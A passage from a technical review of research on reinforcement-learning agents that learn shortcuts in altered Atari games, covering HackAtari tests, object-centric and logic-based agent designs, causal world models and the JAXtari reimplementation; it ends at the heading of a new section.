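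A loss usually stops near −100%, because a player can't do much worse than random play, but a gain has no such limit. On their poster, Delfosse and colleagues draw the changes on a scale that ends at +150% and print several gains as numbers, the largest being 7,064%. A gain that large can occur when the original margin was tiny or when the variant lets a player keep scoring almost without end. A plain average over games would depend mostly on one or two of these values, so counting the games with gains and those with losses is more informative.

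The measure can also understate a failure because it doesn't account for how many points the variant offers. It would do this for PPO's 2024 result in Frostbite with static ice.

### Pixel-based agents

On the poster, Delfosse and colleagues also show how far each kind of agent fell on average in human-normalized score.

| Agent | Input | Average change in human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Pixels | −1.3 |
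| MDQN | Pixels | −1.4 |
| C51 | Pixels | −1.4 |
| i-DQN | Pixels | −1.0 |
| PPO | Pixels | −1.2 |
| IMPALA | Pixels | −0.5 |
| Binary mask | Object silhouettes | −0.7 |
| Planes | Silhouettes by object type | −0.6 |
| OC-NN | Object list | −0.6 |
| SCoBots | Relations between objects | −0.2 |

The scores of five of the six pixel-based algorithms fell by at least the gap between a random player's score and the reference human's. PPO belongs to a different family of algorithms from DQN, but its score fell about as much as those of DQN's relatives, so the problem isn't specific to learning by estimating future reward.

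IMPALA is the exception. It lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, but it started so high that its average normalized score stayed above 1.0, the level of the expert human. For example, an agent that starts with a normalized score of 3 and loses 60% of it still has 1.2.

On the altered games, the best pixel-based agent still outscored an expert on average, so its scores alone don't support the title's claim that it is far from human intelligence. That claim has to rest on the agent losing more than half its score on games that ordinary players mostly find no harder. This difference is good evidence that IMPALA's policies also depend on details of the training games, but the failure is less complete than that of the Pong agents that could no longer return the ball.

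The study does not establish why IMPALA did better. IMPALA differs from PPO and DQN in how it collects and corrects its training data, and researchers often pair it with a deeper network. A test that changed only the network or only the algorithm would help separate their effects.

In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues again found that changing the opponent's behaviour kept agents from catching the ball. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary on the group's university website, adds that against the lazier opponent the agents select actions that make no sense to a human observer. These actions are more informative than the drop in score, because a player who follows the ball would have no reason to choose them. The explanation also predicts that the paddle goes to the opponent's height, which this evidence doesn't show.

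### Object-centric agents

If pixel-based agents fail because the altered screens look unfamiliar, agents that receive only objects should do much better. Delfosse and colleagues found that they did when only colours changed, which barely affected the object-centric agents. This result follows partly from the input format, since a binary-mask agent receives only silhouettes and gets the same input whether Freeway's cars are black or red.

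These agents still do worse when the rules of the games change. Their input, a list of objects, stays accurate when a car stops or Pong's opponent stands still, but the objects behave differently than in training. An unfamiliar picture therefore can't explain all the failures. The agents may have learned to rely on regularities in how objects move, just as the decision tree in Pong used the distance between the two paddles. They may also respond badly when familiar objects appear in combinations of positions they have never encountered.

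The object-centric agents have clearly smaller drops in the table, but some of these drops may be small because the agents' original scores were lower, especially for the two designs with a fifth of the usual training. An agent that starts at 0.5 can't lose much more than 0.5 unless it does worse than random play, and an agent that loses 1.4 must have started at about 1.4 or higher.

Relative losses avoid this problem, and by that measure SCoBots still did well. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, whereas IMPALA kept at least half its score on only five. Named relations between objects seem to have helped the agents cope with altered games, a better result than the concept bottleneck achieved in Pong alone.

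In its summary, TU Darmstadt more harshly says that both deep and current object-centric agents fail to perform well on simplifications. That is fair in that neither type has solved the problem, but the average drop for SCoBots was about a sixth of the drop for PPO.

### Limits of the tests and later responses

Delfosse's group has stated limits of this approach in papers before and after the 2025 study. In 2024, the group noted that HackAtari covers only Atari games and that the findings may not carry over to more complex settings, such as three-dimensional environments or real-time strategy games. The 2025 study added games, agents and human players but stayed within Atari.

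In their October 2026 paper, *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues address the argument's weak point more directly, warning that some modifications don't meaningfully test generalization because they change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game behaviour and rewards separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder variants. Averaging results from Kangaroo without monkeys, where the best policy changes, and LazyEnemy, where following the ball still works, combines two different kinds of failure.

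The study has had little formal scrutiny. Delfosse and colleagues presented it in 2025 at a workshop of the Reinforcement Learning Conference and at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning, and the average drops on their poster match those in the preprint. There seem to be no public reviews or published replies. In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues still cited the paper as a preprint, but they reused its test on games they had rebuilt from scratch.

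## Object-centric and logic-based agents after 2025: what makes them sturdier

In the May 2025 tests, object-centric agents did well when only colours changed but lost more of their score when objects behaved differently. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 are meant to help with both kinds of change, some by altering the form in which an agent receives the objects and others by giving it pretrained features or logical rules. Pong is still a hard test for all of them, because an agent that ignores colour, background and screen position can still steer by the opponent's paddle.

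### Masks and channels

An agent can receive objects as images instead of lists. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) added hand-designed object representations to Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, and its score in Frostbite rose substantially. Blüml and colleagues tested the idea on altered games in their 2025 preprint. Their method, OCCAM, draws a box around each object and blanks out the rest of the screen, and an ordinary image-processing network plays from what remains. They compared four versions. Binary masks and planes (also called object channels, with one image per type of object) are the silhouette designs from the May 2025 tests. Object masks keep the original pixels inside each box, and class masks give each type of object its own shade.

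In all four, an object's place in the image still matches its place on the screen. The team trained PPO on the original games with each version, with ordinary pixels, and with a plain list of object properties, using three random seeds and 40 million frames for each kind of agent. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Input | Pong | Opponent hidden | LazyEnemy | LazyEnemy, sticky actions |
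|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21.0 | not tested | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Object masks | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Binary masks | 21.0 | 21.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Class masks | 21.0 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Planes | 21.0 | 21.0 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| Object list | 21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 | −19.3 |

The masked agents won every point with the opponent hidden, so they must have been following the ball. Yet most lost points when the opponent was visible and stood still. A misleadingly placed paddle may still have influenced their moves. The lazy opponent also hits the ball from unusual positions, so the ball may take paths that the agents rarely saw in training, whereas hiding the opponent doesn't change its shots.

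The ranking of the four masks is uncertain. Object masks did best without sticky actions, but planes did best with them. Without sticky actions, the 95% confidence interval for binary masks runs from −2 to 20, or from a narrow defeat to an almost perfect win. The table does establish that all four masks beat pixels and the object list on LazyEnemy.

Blüml and colleagues attribute this to their network's architecture. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle when the agent returns it, so the network may link the ball to that paddle more readily than it links the two paddles, which are far apart. The pixel-based agents also had a convolutional network but failed, so if the explanation is right, combining neighbouring pixels first helps only once the background is removed.

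Masking isn't always necessary either. Without sticky actions, a pixel-based C51 agent trained by other researchers scored 18.0 on LazyEnemy, higher than three of the four masked agents. With sticky actions it scored only 1.3, although its score in ordinary Pong was also lower, at 10.8.

#### What the masks hide

Masks that kept less colour withstood recolouring better. In one recoloured version of River Raid, the pixel-based PPO agents fell from 7,849 points to 392, while agents with binary masks stayed at about 8,100. Object masks protect less because they keep the colours inside the boxes. When the two boxers changed colour, agents with object masks fell from 97 to 77 points, while agents with binary masks fell only from 99 to 96.

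Sorting objects by type into separate input planes can also make agents sensitive to changes in appearance. In a version of Amidar that draws the enemies as pigs, agents using these planes dropped from 526 points to 108, while agents using binary masks lost no points. The software probably assigned the pigs to a different plane from the usual enemies, which greatly changed the input.

None of the masked agents solved Freeway with stationary cars. The cars stop at the edge of the screen, which makes crossing trivial, but agents with object or binary masks scored zero and those with planes averaged 7.8. Pixel-based C51 and MDQN agents scored 38.5 and 40.0 on the same variant with sticky actions, compared with about 33 in normal traffic. All the masked agents learned with PPO, so the algorithm or another training detail may matter more here than the form of the input.

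In River Raid, the masks made agents worse at coping with a changed river. They hide the river, so an agent has to learn its course by playing. When Blüml and colleagues made the river straight, agents with masks fell from about 8,000 points to between 2,700 and 2,950. The pixel-based PPO agents, which could see the banks, kept 6,689 of their 7,849 points. Ms. Pac-Man shows a similar pattern. Agents with planes, which could not see the maze walls, scored 7,188, more than twice the pixel-based agents' 3,174, but they averaged fewer than 300 points in each of three other mazes. An agent that cannot see the walls has little choice but to memorize them. But the pixel-based agents also did badly in the new mazes, so seeing the walls was not enough to prevent memorization.

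*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), the team's revised study, published in a journal, reports that object channels make agents much more robust to changed conditions, and that adding channels to raw pixels also works better than pixels alone. Including the pixels lets the agent see the river and the maze again, but it also brings back the colours and textures that misled the pixel-based agents, so the agent has to learn to rely on the channels instead.

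### Coordinates relative to the player

The agents with an object list did worst in the Pong tests. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary object lists are unhelpful because they give each object's position on the screen, while the right move usually depends on where the object is relative to the player. An agent may therefore have to relearn the same response for every part of the screen.

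Their alternative, ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor), picks one object as the anchor and describes every other object from there. In most Atari games the anchor is the player's character, and in Pong it is the agent's paddle. If object i has position p_i and velocity v_i, and the anchor has position p_a and velocity v_a, the agent receives

Δp_i = p_i − p_a and Δv_i = v_i − v_a

The general formula also rotates the scene to match the direction the anchor faces, but Atari players have no meaningful direction, so subtraction is enough.

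Shifting the whole scene by a distance b changes nothing, because b cancels:

(p_i + b) − (p_a + b) = p_i − p_a

The Pong frame from the concept-bottleneck example shows what this guarantee covers. Positions are in pixels from the top left, so a negative vertical difference means an object is above the agent's paddle.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Agent | Ball relative to agent | Opponent relative to agent |
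|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | (100, 60) | (16, 64) | (140, 140) | (−40, −80) | (−124, −76) |
| Everything 10 pixels lower | (100, 70) | (16, 74) | (140, 150) | (−40, −80) | (−124, −76) |
| Opponent stopped at 150 | (100, 60) | (16, 150) | (140, 140) | (−40, −80) | (−124, 10) |

The agent receives the same numbers in the first two rows, so it must respond the same way. In the last row the opponent has moved relative to everything else, from 76 pixels above the agent to 10 pixels below. An agent that follows the ball still moves up, while one that follows the opponent now moves down. The formula makes both rules equally easy to express. The concept-bottleneck agents had already learned to follow the opponent, even though their inputs included distances between objects.

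#### The transformer

The ORBiT agent combines these coordinates with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It turns each object into a vector of 128 numbers. Three layers then compare every object with every other and update the vectors. The network averages the updated vectors before choosing a move, so the order of the objects doesn't matter and their number can vary.

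Derstroff and colleagues trained ORBiT on 13 Atari games with PPO, using five random seeds and 40 million frames. As a control, they trained an otherwise identical transformer on absolute instead of relative coordinates. Across the original games, relative coordinates raised the interquartile mean of the human-normalized scores from 0.54 to 1.10. Pixel-based PPO reached 0.69. In a simpler network without a transformer, relative coordinates raised the score from 0.62 to 0.77.

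Moving the picture within the frame tests the guarantee directly. The absolute-coordinate transformer lost half its score and the pixel-based agent lost 88%, while ORBiT lost about 1%, which the team attributes to chance variation between games. This property is useful, but an agent that takes the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle would also pass this test.

#### Ten altered games

The tests on HackAtari variants are more informative about shortcuts. For each of ten games, the team calculated how much of its score an agent retained:

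retained share = (variant score − minimum score) / (original score − minimum score)

ORBiT lost 4% by this measure, the pixel-based agent lost 7%, and the transformer with absolute coordinates lost 30%. The simpler network lost 7% with relative coordinates and 62% with absolute ones. The average scores for each game show where these losses came from, with the original's score before the arrow and the variant's after it.

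| Game and variant | ORBiT | Transformer, absolute coordinates | Pixel-based PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien, last egg | 1,511 → 1,584 | 474 → 100 | 1,644 → 1,908 |
| Amidar, enemies as pigs | 195 → 189 | 105 → 185 | 578 → 591 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 90 → 92 | −11 → −11 | 92 → 91 |
| Breakout, gravity | 330 → 277 | 323 → 273 | 205 → 185 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
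| Frostbite, floes repositioned | 261 → 215 | 258 → 118 | 285 → 46 |
| Kangaroo, random start | 3,526 → 3,406 | 4,946 → 4,828 | 6,188 → 6,006 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, level 2 | 2,449 → 214 | 217 → 413 | 3,907 → 466 |
| Pong, opponent hidden | 13 → 14 | 18 → −20 | 17 → 17 |
| Space Invaders, left shield removed | 513 → 530 | 424 → 388 | 735 → 622 |

In Pong, the transformer with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −20, retaining about 3% of its score as measured from −21, while ORBiT lost nothing. The simpler network also lost nothing with relative coordinates, scoring 18 in both versions of the game, but fell from 18 to −19 with absolute ones.

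The successes are easier to interpret than the failures, which may come partly from whatever replaced the opponent's entry in the input. An agent that wins comfortably without any information about the opponent must be using the ball. Relative coordinates therefore helped these agents learn to play without that information, even though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

The ten variants did not include LazyEnemy, so it is unknown whether a visible opponent that stands still would mislead ORBiT. The masked agents had perfect scores with the opponent hidden but still lost points on LazyEnemy, so a similar drop for ORBiT is quite possible.

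ORBiT also scored lower than the other agents in ordinary Pong. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the game is harder without absolute positions, which is plausible because the ball bounces off walls that aren't in the object list. But the simpler network scored 18 with the same relative coordinates, so the lack of absolute positions can't be the whole reason.

#### Why the pixel-based agent looks so sturdy

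A loss of 7% is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 study, in which pixel-based PPO lost an average of 1.2 points of human-normalized score. The choice of variants accounts for part of the difference. None of the ten variants only recolours a game, although new colours had ruined the scores of pixel-based agents in River Raid and Boxing. This agent also had no trouble with the stationary cars in Freeway, whereas pixel-based PPO had scored only 7.3 in the version that Blüml and colleagues used.

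The Pong result is probably uninformative about the pixel-based agent. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that such agents fell to the level of random play when the opponent disappeared. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows a pixel-based PPO agent moving the wrong way and missing the ball. However, HackAtari's option for hiding the opponent leaves the paddle on the screen. If Derstroff and colleagues used that option without also painting over the paddle, their pixel-based agent was playing ordinary Pong both times, which would explain the identical scores of 17.

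The measure also differs. The May 2025 result averaged changes in human-normalized score, which gives more weight to games in which an agent starts far above human level. The retained share treats a loss of half the score the same in every game, but it can make a poor agent look robust. For example, the absolute-coordinate transformer lost in Boxing by 11 points both before and after the change, which counts as retaining its full score.

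The pixel-based agent's two worst results were in Frostbite, where it kept only about 16% of its score, and Ms. Pac-Man, where it kept 12%, but an interquartile mean probably leaves out most of the results from those games. A plain average of the shares kept in all ten games, calculated from the scores in the table and taking −100 as the minimum score in Boxing, gives a loss of about 18% for the pixel-based agent and 12% for ORBiT.

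The plain average is also flawed, because it puts the absolute-coordinate transformer's loss at only 16% after that agent's very low scores in Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man happened to rise. The scores for individual games are more reliable than any of these averages. They show that ORBiT coped with nine of the ten changes but, like the pixel-based agent, failed when Ms. Pac-Man had a new maze.

#### Choosing the anchor

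A person has to choose the anchor, and performance depends heavily on that choice. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in Tag, a simple game they created in which the player chases a moving target among distracting objects. ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made 1.4 with a fixed landmark, about the same as the transformer with absolute coordinates (1.8), and 0.7 with a distracting object.

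In Pong, anchoring the coordinates to the ball might weaken the shortcut more than anchoring them to the agent's paddle. The opponent stays close to the ball's height in ordinary play, so the opponent's entry would stay near zero and reveal little about where to move. The agent's own entry would contain the distance it needs to close. The team anchored coordinates to the ball in a simulated table-football game, but not in Pong. Choosing the ball requires knowing in advance that it matters, much as pruning a concept bottleneck requires knowing that the opponent is irrelevant.

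### Pretrained vision models

Masks and relative coordinates both need software that finds the objects. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Piccoli, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses networks that learned to process game images before any reward was involved. The researchers work at the University of Pisa, and one is also at the University of Alberta, so this is a rare use of HackAtari outside TU Darmstadt, where most of the research on these altered games comes from.

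The team collected a million frames of random play from each game and trained several networks on them. One learned to separate moving objects from the background, another to find key points on objects, and another to summarize the state of the game. The team then froze these networks and trained an agent with PPO to combine their outputs:

R = Σ w_i · E_i

Here E_i is the output of network i, converted to a common size, and R is the description the agent uses to choose a move. A small additional network sets the weights w_i for each screen, and the weights add up to 1. The agent can therefore rely on different networks at different points in a game.

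These agents were trained on ordinary Pong, where they scored a perfect 21, and averaged 13.6 on LazyEnemy. Piccoli and colleagues compare this with −12.6 for ordinary PPO. That figure exactly matches the 2024 HackAtari result and seems to come from it, so the comparison probably mixes two experiments. PPO's score on LazyEnemy varies with the set-up, and Blüml and colleagues measured −4.4 and −7.1 with their own agents. The pretrained networks still score well above all three PPO figures.

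It is less clear why the pretrained networks helped. In random play the opponent's height matches the ball's almost perfectly, so the pretraining frames contained the same misleading correlation as the game. But learning to separate moving objects favors representing the ball distinctly, whether or not it is the easiest cue for winning points. This may make the ball easier for the agent to use once training with rewards begins. Testing the agent on LazyEnemy with each pretrained network removed would show whether this is the reason.

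The team also tested Breakout with 25 combinations of paddle and brick colours. The ordinary PPO agents, which the team trained themselves for this test, averaged about 13 points, compared with roughly 400 in the normal game. This independently confirms that changed colours can ruin a pixel-based agent. The agents with pretrained networks averaged about 45, still a small fraction of their normal 350 to 400. Agents using binary masks did far better, scoring 349 after the paddle and ball changed colour, compared with 360 before.

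Pretraining can also introduce a weakness. Random players rarely clear many bricks in Breakout, so the pretraining data included few screens from late in the game. The agents at first scored only about 100, even with the normal colours. The score rose to 346 when the team added frames from expert play.

### Logical rules during training

Better features don't help much when the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, as it does in Kangaroo by favouring punches over climbing. In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) use logical rules to get an agent past this problem, then remove the rules.

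They first train a set of "options", which are small policies for subtasks such as climbing up, on suitable HackAtari variants. A logic program reads the list of objects and chooses among the options. Meanwhile, an ordinary neural network learns to play from pixels. During pretraining, the probability of each action is a mixture of the two:

π(action) = β_L · π_L(action) + β_N · π_N(action)

π_L comes from the logic program and its options, and π_N from the neural network. The weights β_L and β_N add up to 1, and the system learns how to set them for each screen. After pretraining, the neural network continues alone with the game's normal reward. It then needs no rules or object lists, so it plays as fast as any other pixel-based agent.

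Ye and colleagues used a simpler procedure for DQN and C51, training the networks on recordings of games played by the logic program. The team then counted how often each agent reached each floor in Kangaroo.

| Agent | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, DQN or C51 without pretraining | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logic program with its options | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| PPO with logical pretraining | 100% | 60% | 50% |
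| DQN or C51 with logical pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary PPO averaged 14,592 points in Kangaroo and never reached the second floor. The neural part of the pretrained PPO agent scored only 2,754 at the end of pretraining, but 131,842 after further training with the normal reward. An agent can evidently score far more points by climbing than by punching, but ordinary training did not lead it to climb.

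The floor counts show that the agents overcame the reward trap, but not that they would find the joey by another route. People wrote the rules, and the game restarted at the first level instead of advancing, so the agents replayed the same level each time. An agent could therefore succeed by memorizing the way up.

The method also depends on good rules. PPO, DQN and C51 all scored lower in Seaquest after logical pretraining than after normal training. PPO averaged 1,802 instead of 3,247. Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or options for that game may have been poorly designed.

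One of their comparison methods was BlendRL, a 2025 system by Shindo and colleagues that keeps logical rules alongside a neural network in the finished agent. The pretrained and further trained agents scored far higher than BlendRL in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. These scores came from the original games, so they don't establish which approach copes better with altered ones.

Another option is to learn the rules themselves. In *Kintsugi*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn policies by repairing knowledge bases that a computer can run. Editing can remove a shortcut once someone has found it, as Kohler and colleagues showed with their one-line change to a Pong program, but finding it is harder. A repair method that reacts to failures would probably leave a rule that follows the opponent unchanged, because that rule rarely fails in ordinary Pong.

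### Causal world models

Dillies and colleagues address the source of the Pong correlation, in which the opponent's height predicts the ball's height but doesn't cause it. The ball's path depends on its own position and speed until it hits something. An agent that planned its moves with a correct model of these causes could ignore the opponent while the ball is approaching, so freezing the opponent would make no difference.

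Their tool, COMET, tries to extract such a model from a game's memory. It works in several steps:

1. It records the screen, the memory and the player's actions during play, and detects the objects on each screen.
2. It searches for short formulas that link each object's properties to memory cells. For example, it might find that the ball's height equals the value of one cell minus 14.
3. It searches for formulas that describe how those cells change. If a cell grows at each step by the value of another cell, the other cell probably holds a speed, and the tool adds it to the search.
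4. When it finds no new cells, a language model (GPT-4o) labels each one with its likely meaning.

The team applied COMET to one human-played game each of Pong and Freeway, about 8,000 steps long. In Pong, it correctly identified memory cells 58 and 56 as storing the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds. The team checked such results by editing the cells and watching the screen. For example, if the horizontal speed is set to zero, the ball should move only vertically.

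However, COMET wrongly equated the speed of the opponent's paddle with the ball's vertical speed. The paddle actually moves towards the ball, but the two speeds match on most steps and the formula that equates them is simpler, so the search selected it. COMET is designed to separate causes from correlations, but here it picked up a version of the same correlation that misleads the agents.

An edit can expose the mistake. If a researcher sets the ball's vertical speed to zero while the ball is above the opponent, COMET's formula predicts that the paddle will stay still, but the real paddle will move up. Dillies and colleagues plan to build such interventions into the tool so it can test its own formulas. They also suggest having a language model choose the more sensible rule.

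The team did not train an agent with the extracted models, so the promised benefit for playing altered games is still untested. The method also needs access to the game's internal memory, which the team acknowledges is less realistic than learning from observations alone. A programmer can also use a model of a game's exact rules to rewrite the game. The team's first rebuilt version of Pong ran 30 to 100 times faster than the original on a graphics processor.

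## Rebuilding the games and training on many variants (2026)

After first rebuilding Pong, the HackAtari group rewrote dozens of other games. In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues presented JAXtari, a collection of 45 Atari games that they and students at TU Darmstadt had programmed from scratch in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for graphics processors. They published the source code so that other researchers could change it.

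### Why the group moved on from memory edits

RAM edits cannot move Kangaroo's ladders because their positions are not stored in RAM. In JAXtari, the positions are values in the source code, and ready-made modifications centre the ladders, mirror their positions or add a fourth ladder to each level.

When a ladder moves, an agent that has learned to climb should walk to the new position, while one that has memorized a route should go to the old position and get stuck. The agents that Ye and colleagues pretrained with logical rules would be good candidates for this test because they reached the top floor on a level that never changed.

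The other reason for rebuilding the games was speed. The ALE runs on an ordinary processor and simulates one game after another, while the neural network usually trains on a graphics processor. JAXtari runs both on the graphics processor, with thousands of copies of a game at once. With 2,048 copies, PPO agents learning from pixels completed 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average, and in under an hour on each of 15 games. Agents learning from object lists needed about 8 minutes. At four frames per step, 100 million steps are 400 million frames, which is twice the usual amount and equals about 77 days of continuous play.

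On Jaxtari, the project's documentation site, the developers advertise training up to 16,000 times faster. Such a peak ratio depends heavily on the system chosen for comparison, so the training times are more useful.

### Two kinds of modification

An internal modification replaces part of the game's source code before JAX compiles it. This part can be a constant (such as a car's speed), a collision rule, a sprite, or the whole function that controls an enemy. A post-step modification alters the outcome after the game has computed its next state as usual, for example by moving an object, changing the reward or ending the episode.

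Delfosse and colleagues demonstrate both by removing Kangaroo's monkeys. Their internal version replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. Their post-step version lets the function run, then has to clear the monkeys from the game's state after every step. This is much like a RAM edit and has a similar weakness: a monkey could hit the player during a step, before the modification removes it.

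A rebuilt Pong also allows a cleaner LazyEnemy, because a researcher can write the pause into the opponent's rule instead of correcting the paddle after every frame. Users don't have to program the variant themselves. JAXAtari's documentation page *Basic Usage* shows how to switch on LazyEnemy with one argument and combine it with a modification that shifts the opponent's paddle sideways (the page uses another spelling of JAXAtari's name).

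The collection is still uneven. Kangaroo has 25 modifications and Pong has ten, but 22 of the 45 games have none yet. These include Amidar and River Raid, which researchers had already tested with memory edits.

### Results on 15 games

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the unmodified versions of 15 games, with three seeds and 10 million steps each. The agents then played the modified games ten times per seed without further training. Their scores fell on most combinations of game and modification, including modifications that made the game simpler. In several games, changing only the sprites ruined a pixel-based agent's play.

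The team measured these drops with a slightly corrected version of the 2025 performance change. The new formula divides by the absolute value of the agent's original margin over random play, which matters for agents that play worse than random. Suppose an agent is 10 points below random play in the original and 5 below it on the variant. The new formula gives this improvement a score of (−5 + 10) / 10 = +0.5, while the old one would have given −0.5.

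Delfosse and colleagues also report that the absolute performance change stays well above zero, which they interpret as a sign of consistent collapses. But large gains would also raise the absolute change, so the mostly negative signed changes are better evidence of collapses.

This study involved no human players. The human scores from 2025 are a reasonable guide to the difficulty of variants that HackAtari also offers, provided the rebuilt game plays like the original. The developers' judgement is the only guide to the difficulty of new variants, such as the moved ladders.

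A chart in the appendix shows performance changes for Pong variants, including LazyEnemy, but the paper's text gives no scores for them and doesn't discuss the Pong shortcut separately. The clearest numbers for LazyEnemy therefore still come from the emulated game.

### Whether the rebuilt games teach the same shortcuts

Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that timing, collisions, object behaviour and rare situations in the rewritten games may differ slightly from the originals, and they advise against treating JAXtari as an exact substitute for the emulator.

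They check each game in four stages:

1. A language model writes a specification of the game from official documentation and old manuals.
2. Another language model compares the new code with this specification, looking for missing rules and for code that matches no documented rule.
3. People review the findings and play the original and the new version side by side.
4. PPO agents train on both versions, and the team compares their learning curves.

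In Frostbite, for example, pressing a button reverses the row of ice the player is standing on and removes one block from the igloo. The second model found that, in the new code, reversing the ice removed no block once the igloo was complete. A human tester then confirmed that the original game works the same way.

This procedure suits rules that a player can notice. The Pong shortcut depends on how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, a finer detail that a manual is unlikely to specify. A researcher could check whether the rebuilt Pong reproduces it by letting an agent play at random and comparing the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball with the 0.996 measured in the original.

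Similar learning curves don't show that agents learn the same strategies in the original and rebuilt games, since both Pong strategies can earn the same scores in training. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents learn the same shortcuts in both versions, but they name only Kangaroo and Bank Heist. The Kangaroo shortcut is probably easy to reproduce, because it comes from the points for punching monkeys, which a programmer can copy exactly.

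The Pong shortcut may well carry over, since any opponent that follows the ball closely also reveals the ball's height. But the paper gives no evidence that a policy trained in one version works in the other without further training. A convincing comparison would involve training agents in each version, testing them on LazyEnemy and recording where their paddles stop.

High scores in the rebuilt games call for the same caution. PPO scored more than 150,000 points in Seaquest after 100 million training steps, which took 43 minutes. The reference human scored 20,182 in the original game. The long training probably explains much of PPO's score, but differences between the two programs may also have contributed. An equally long run in the original would show whether they did.

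### Training on varied games

Fast, editable games make it practical to train an agent on many variants at once. This approach, called domain randomization, varies features of the task so that the agent can't rely on them. In Pong, this means varying the opponent's behaviour.

Suppose the opponent's height is unrelated to the ball's in a share q of the training frames, but has the same average and spread as before. The correlation over all frames then falls from 0.996 to (1 − q) · 0.996. The table shows the typical error of the best straight-line prediction of the ball's height from the opponent's, again assuming a standard deviation of 45 pixels for the ball's height.

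| Share of frames with an unrelated opponent | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.996 | 4 pixels |
| 10% | 0.90 | 20 pixels |
| 25% | 0.75 | 30 pixels |
| 50% | 0.50 | 39 pixels |

The agent's paddle reaches only 8 pixels to either side of its centre. Disturbing a small share of frames is therefore enough to make copying the opponent unreliable overall, although it still works in the undisturbed frames.

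Following the ball now also earns more reward than following the opponent. Suppose one training game in ten is LazyEnemy. Using the scores from the June 2024 tests, an agent that follows the opponent would average 0.9 · 16.0 + 0.1 · (−12.6) = 13.1 points. An agent that follows the ball, and plays each version as well as the agents trained on it, would average 0.9 · 16.0 + 0.1 · 18.1 = 16.2. If all the training games were ordinary Pong, both would average 16.0.

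However, a network can learn different rules for different situations. The last four frames often show whether the opponent is moving along with the ball, so an agent could copy the opponent when it moves and follow the ball when the opponent stands still. That agent would do well in every training game and still use its shortcut in ordinary Pong. Disturbing the opponent by random amounts at random times should make this harder than adding a single variant that the network can recognize.

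So far, the evidence for this remedy is indirect. PPO agents trained only on LazyEnemy learned to play it well, so the ball gives them enough information. In Amidar, random moves at the start of training games also helped agents cope with later changes. Delfosse and colleagues propose training on a mix of JAXtari variants, which they say would add no simulation time, but they report no experiment. In 2025, they had called domain randomization a partial defence that does not stop agents from failing when irrelevant cues disappear.

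Once an agent has trained on a variant, its score there no longer tests how it handles something new. Agents may also overfit to the particular changes in a popular benchmark, according to the 2025 study. A fair experiment in Pong could train agents against a randomly moving opponent and keep LazyEnemy for the final test. At JAXtari's speed, one graphics processor could complete a dozen training runs of 100 million steps in a day.

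### Shortcuts that variation misses

Training on variants weakens only the correlations that the variants disturb. Of JAXtari's ten Pong modifications, only the lazy and the random opponent are designed to change how the opponent responds to the ball. The other eight change things such as colours, the displayed score or a paddle's horizontal position. An agent could train on all eight and still follow the opponent, and its good scores on them would make it look more robust than it is. As with pruning a concept bottleneck, someone has to suspect that the agent relies on the opponent before they can choose variants that disturb that correlation.

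More varied levels don't necessarily help either. Delfosse and colleagues cite CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The coin always lay at the end of the level, and agents still learned to run to the end instead of to the coin.

Training on many variants also does not correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. A Kangaroo agent trained with ladders in many places might still keep punching monkeys and never learn to look for a ladder.

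Some modifications would make training worse. Delfosse and colleagues warn about tests that change a game's objective or best policy, and training on such changes can also teach an agent contradictory lessons. One Kangaroo modification penalizes punching, and another makes touching a bell deadly, although the screen can look the same as in the original. An agent trained on a mix of these versions couldn't tell which rules applied, so it would have to settle for a compromise that might work poorly in all of them.

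The developers assign each modification a category and an expected effect to help researchers distinguish such changes. The names alone can be misleading. In Pong, "lazy_enemy" stops the opponent between shots, while in Tennis the modification with the same name only slows it down.

### Vision-language models on Atari games

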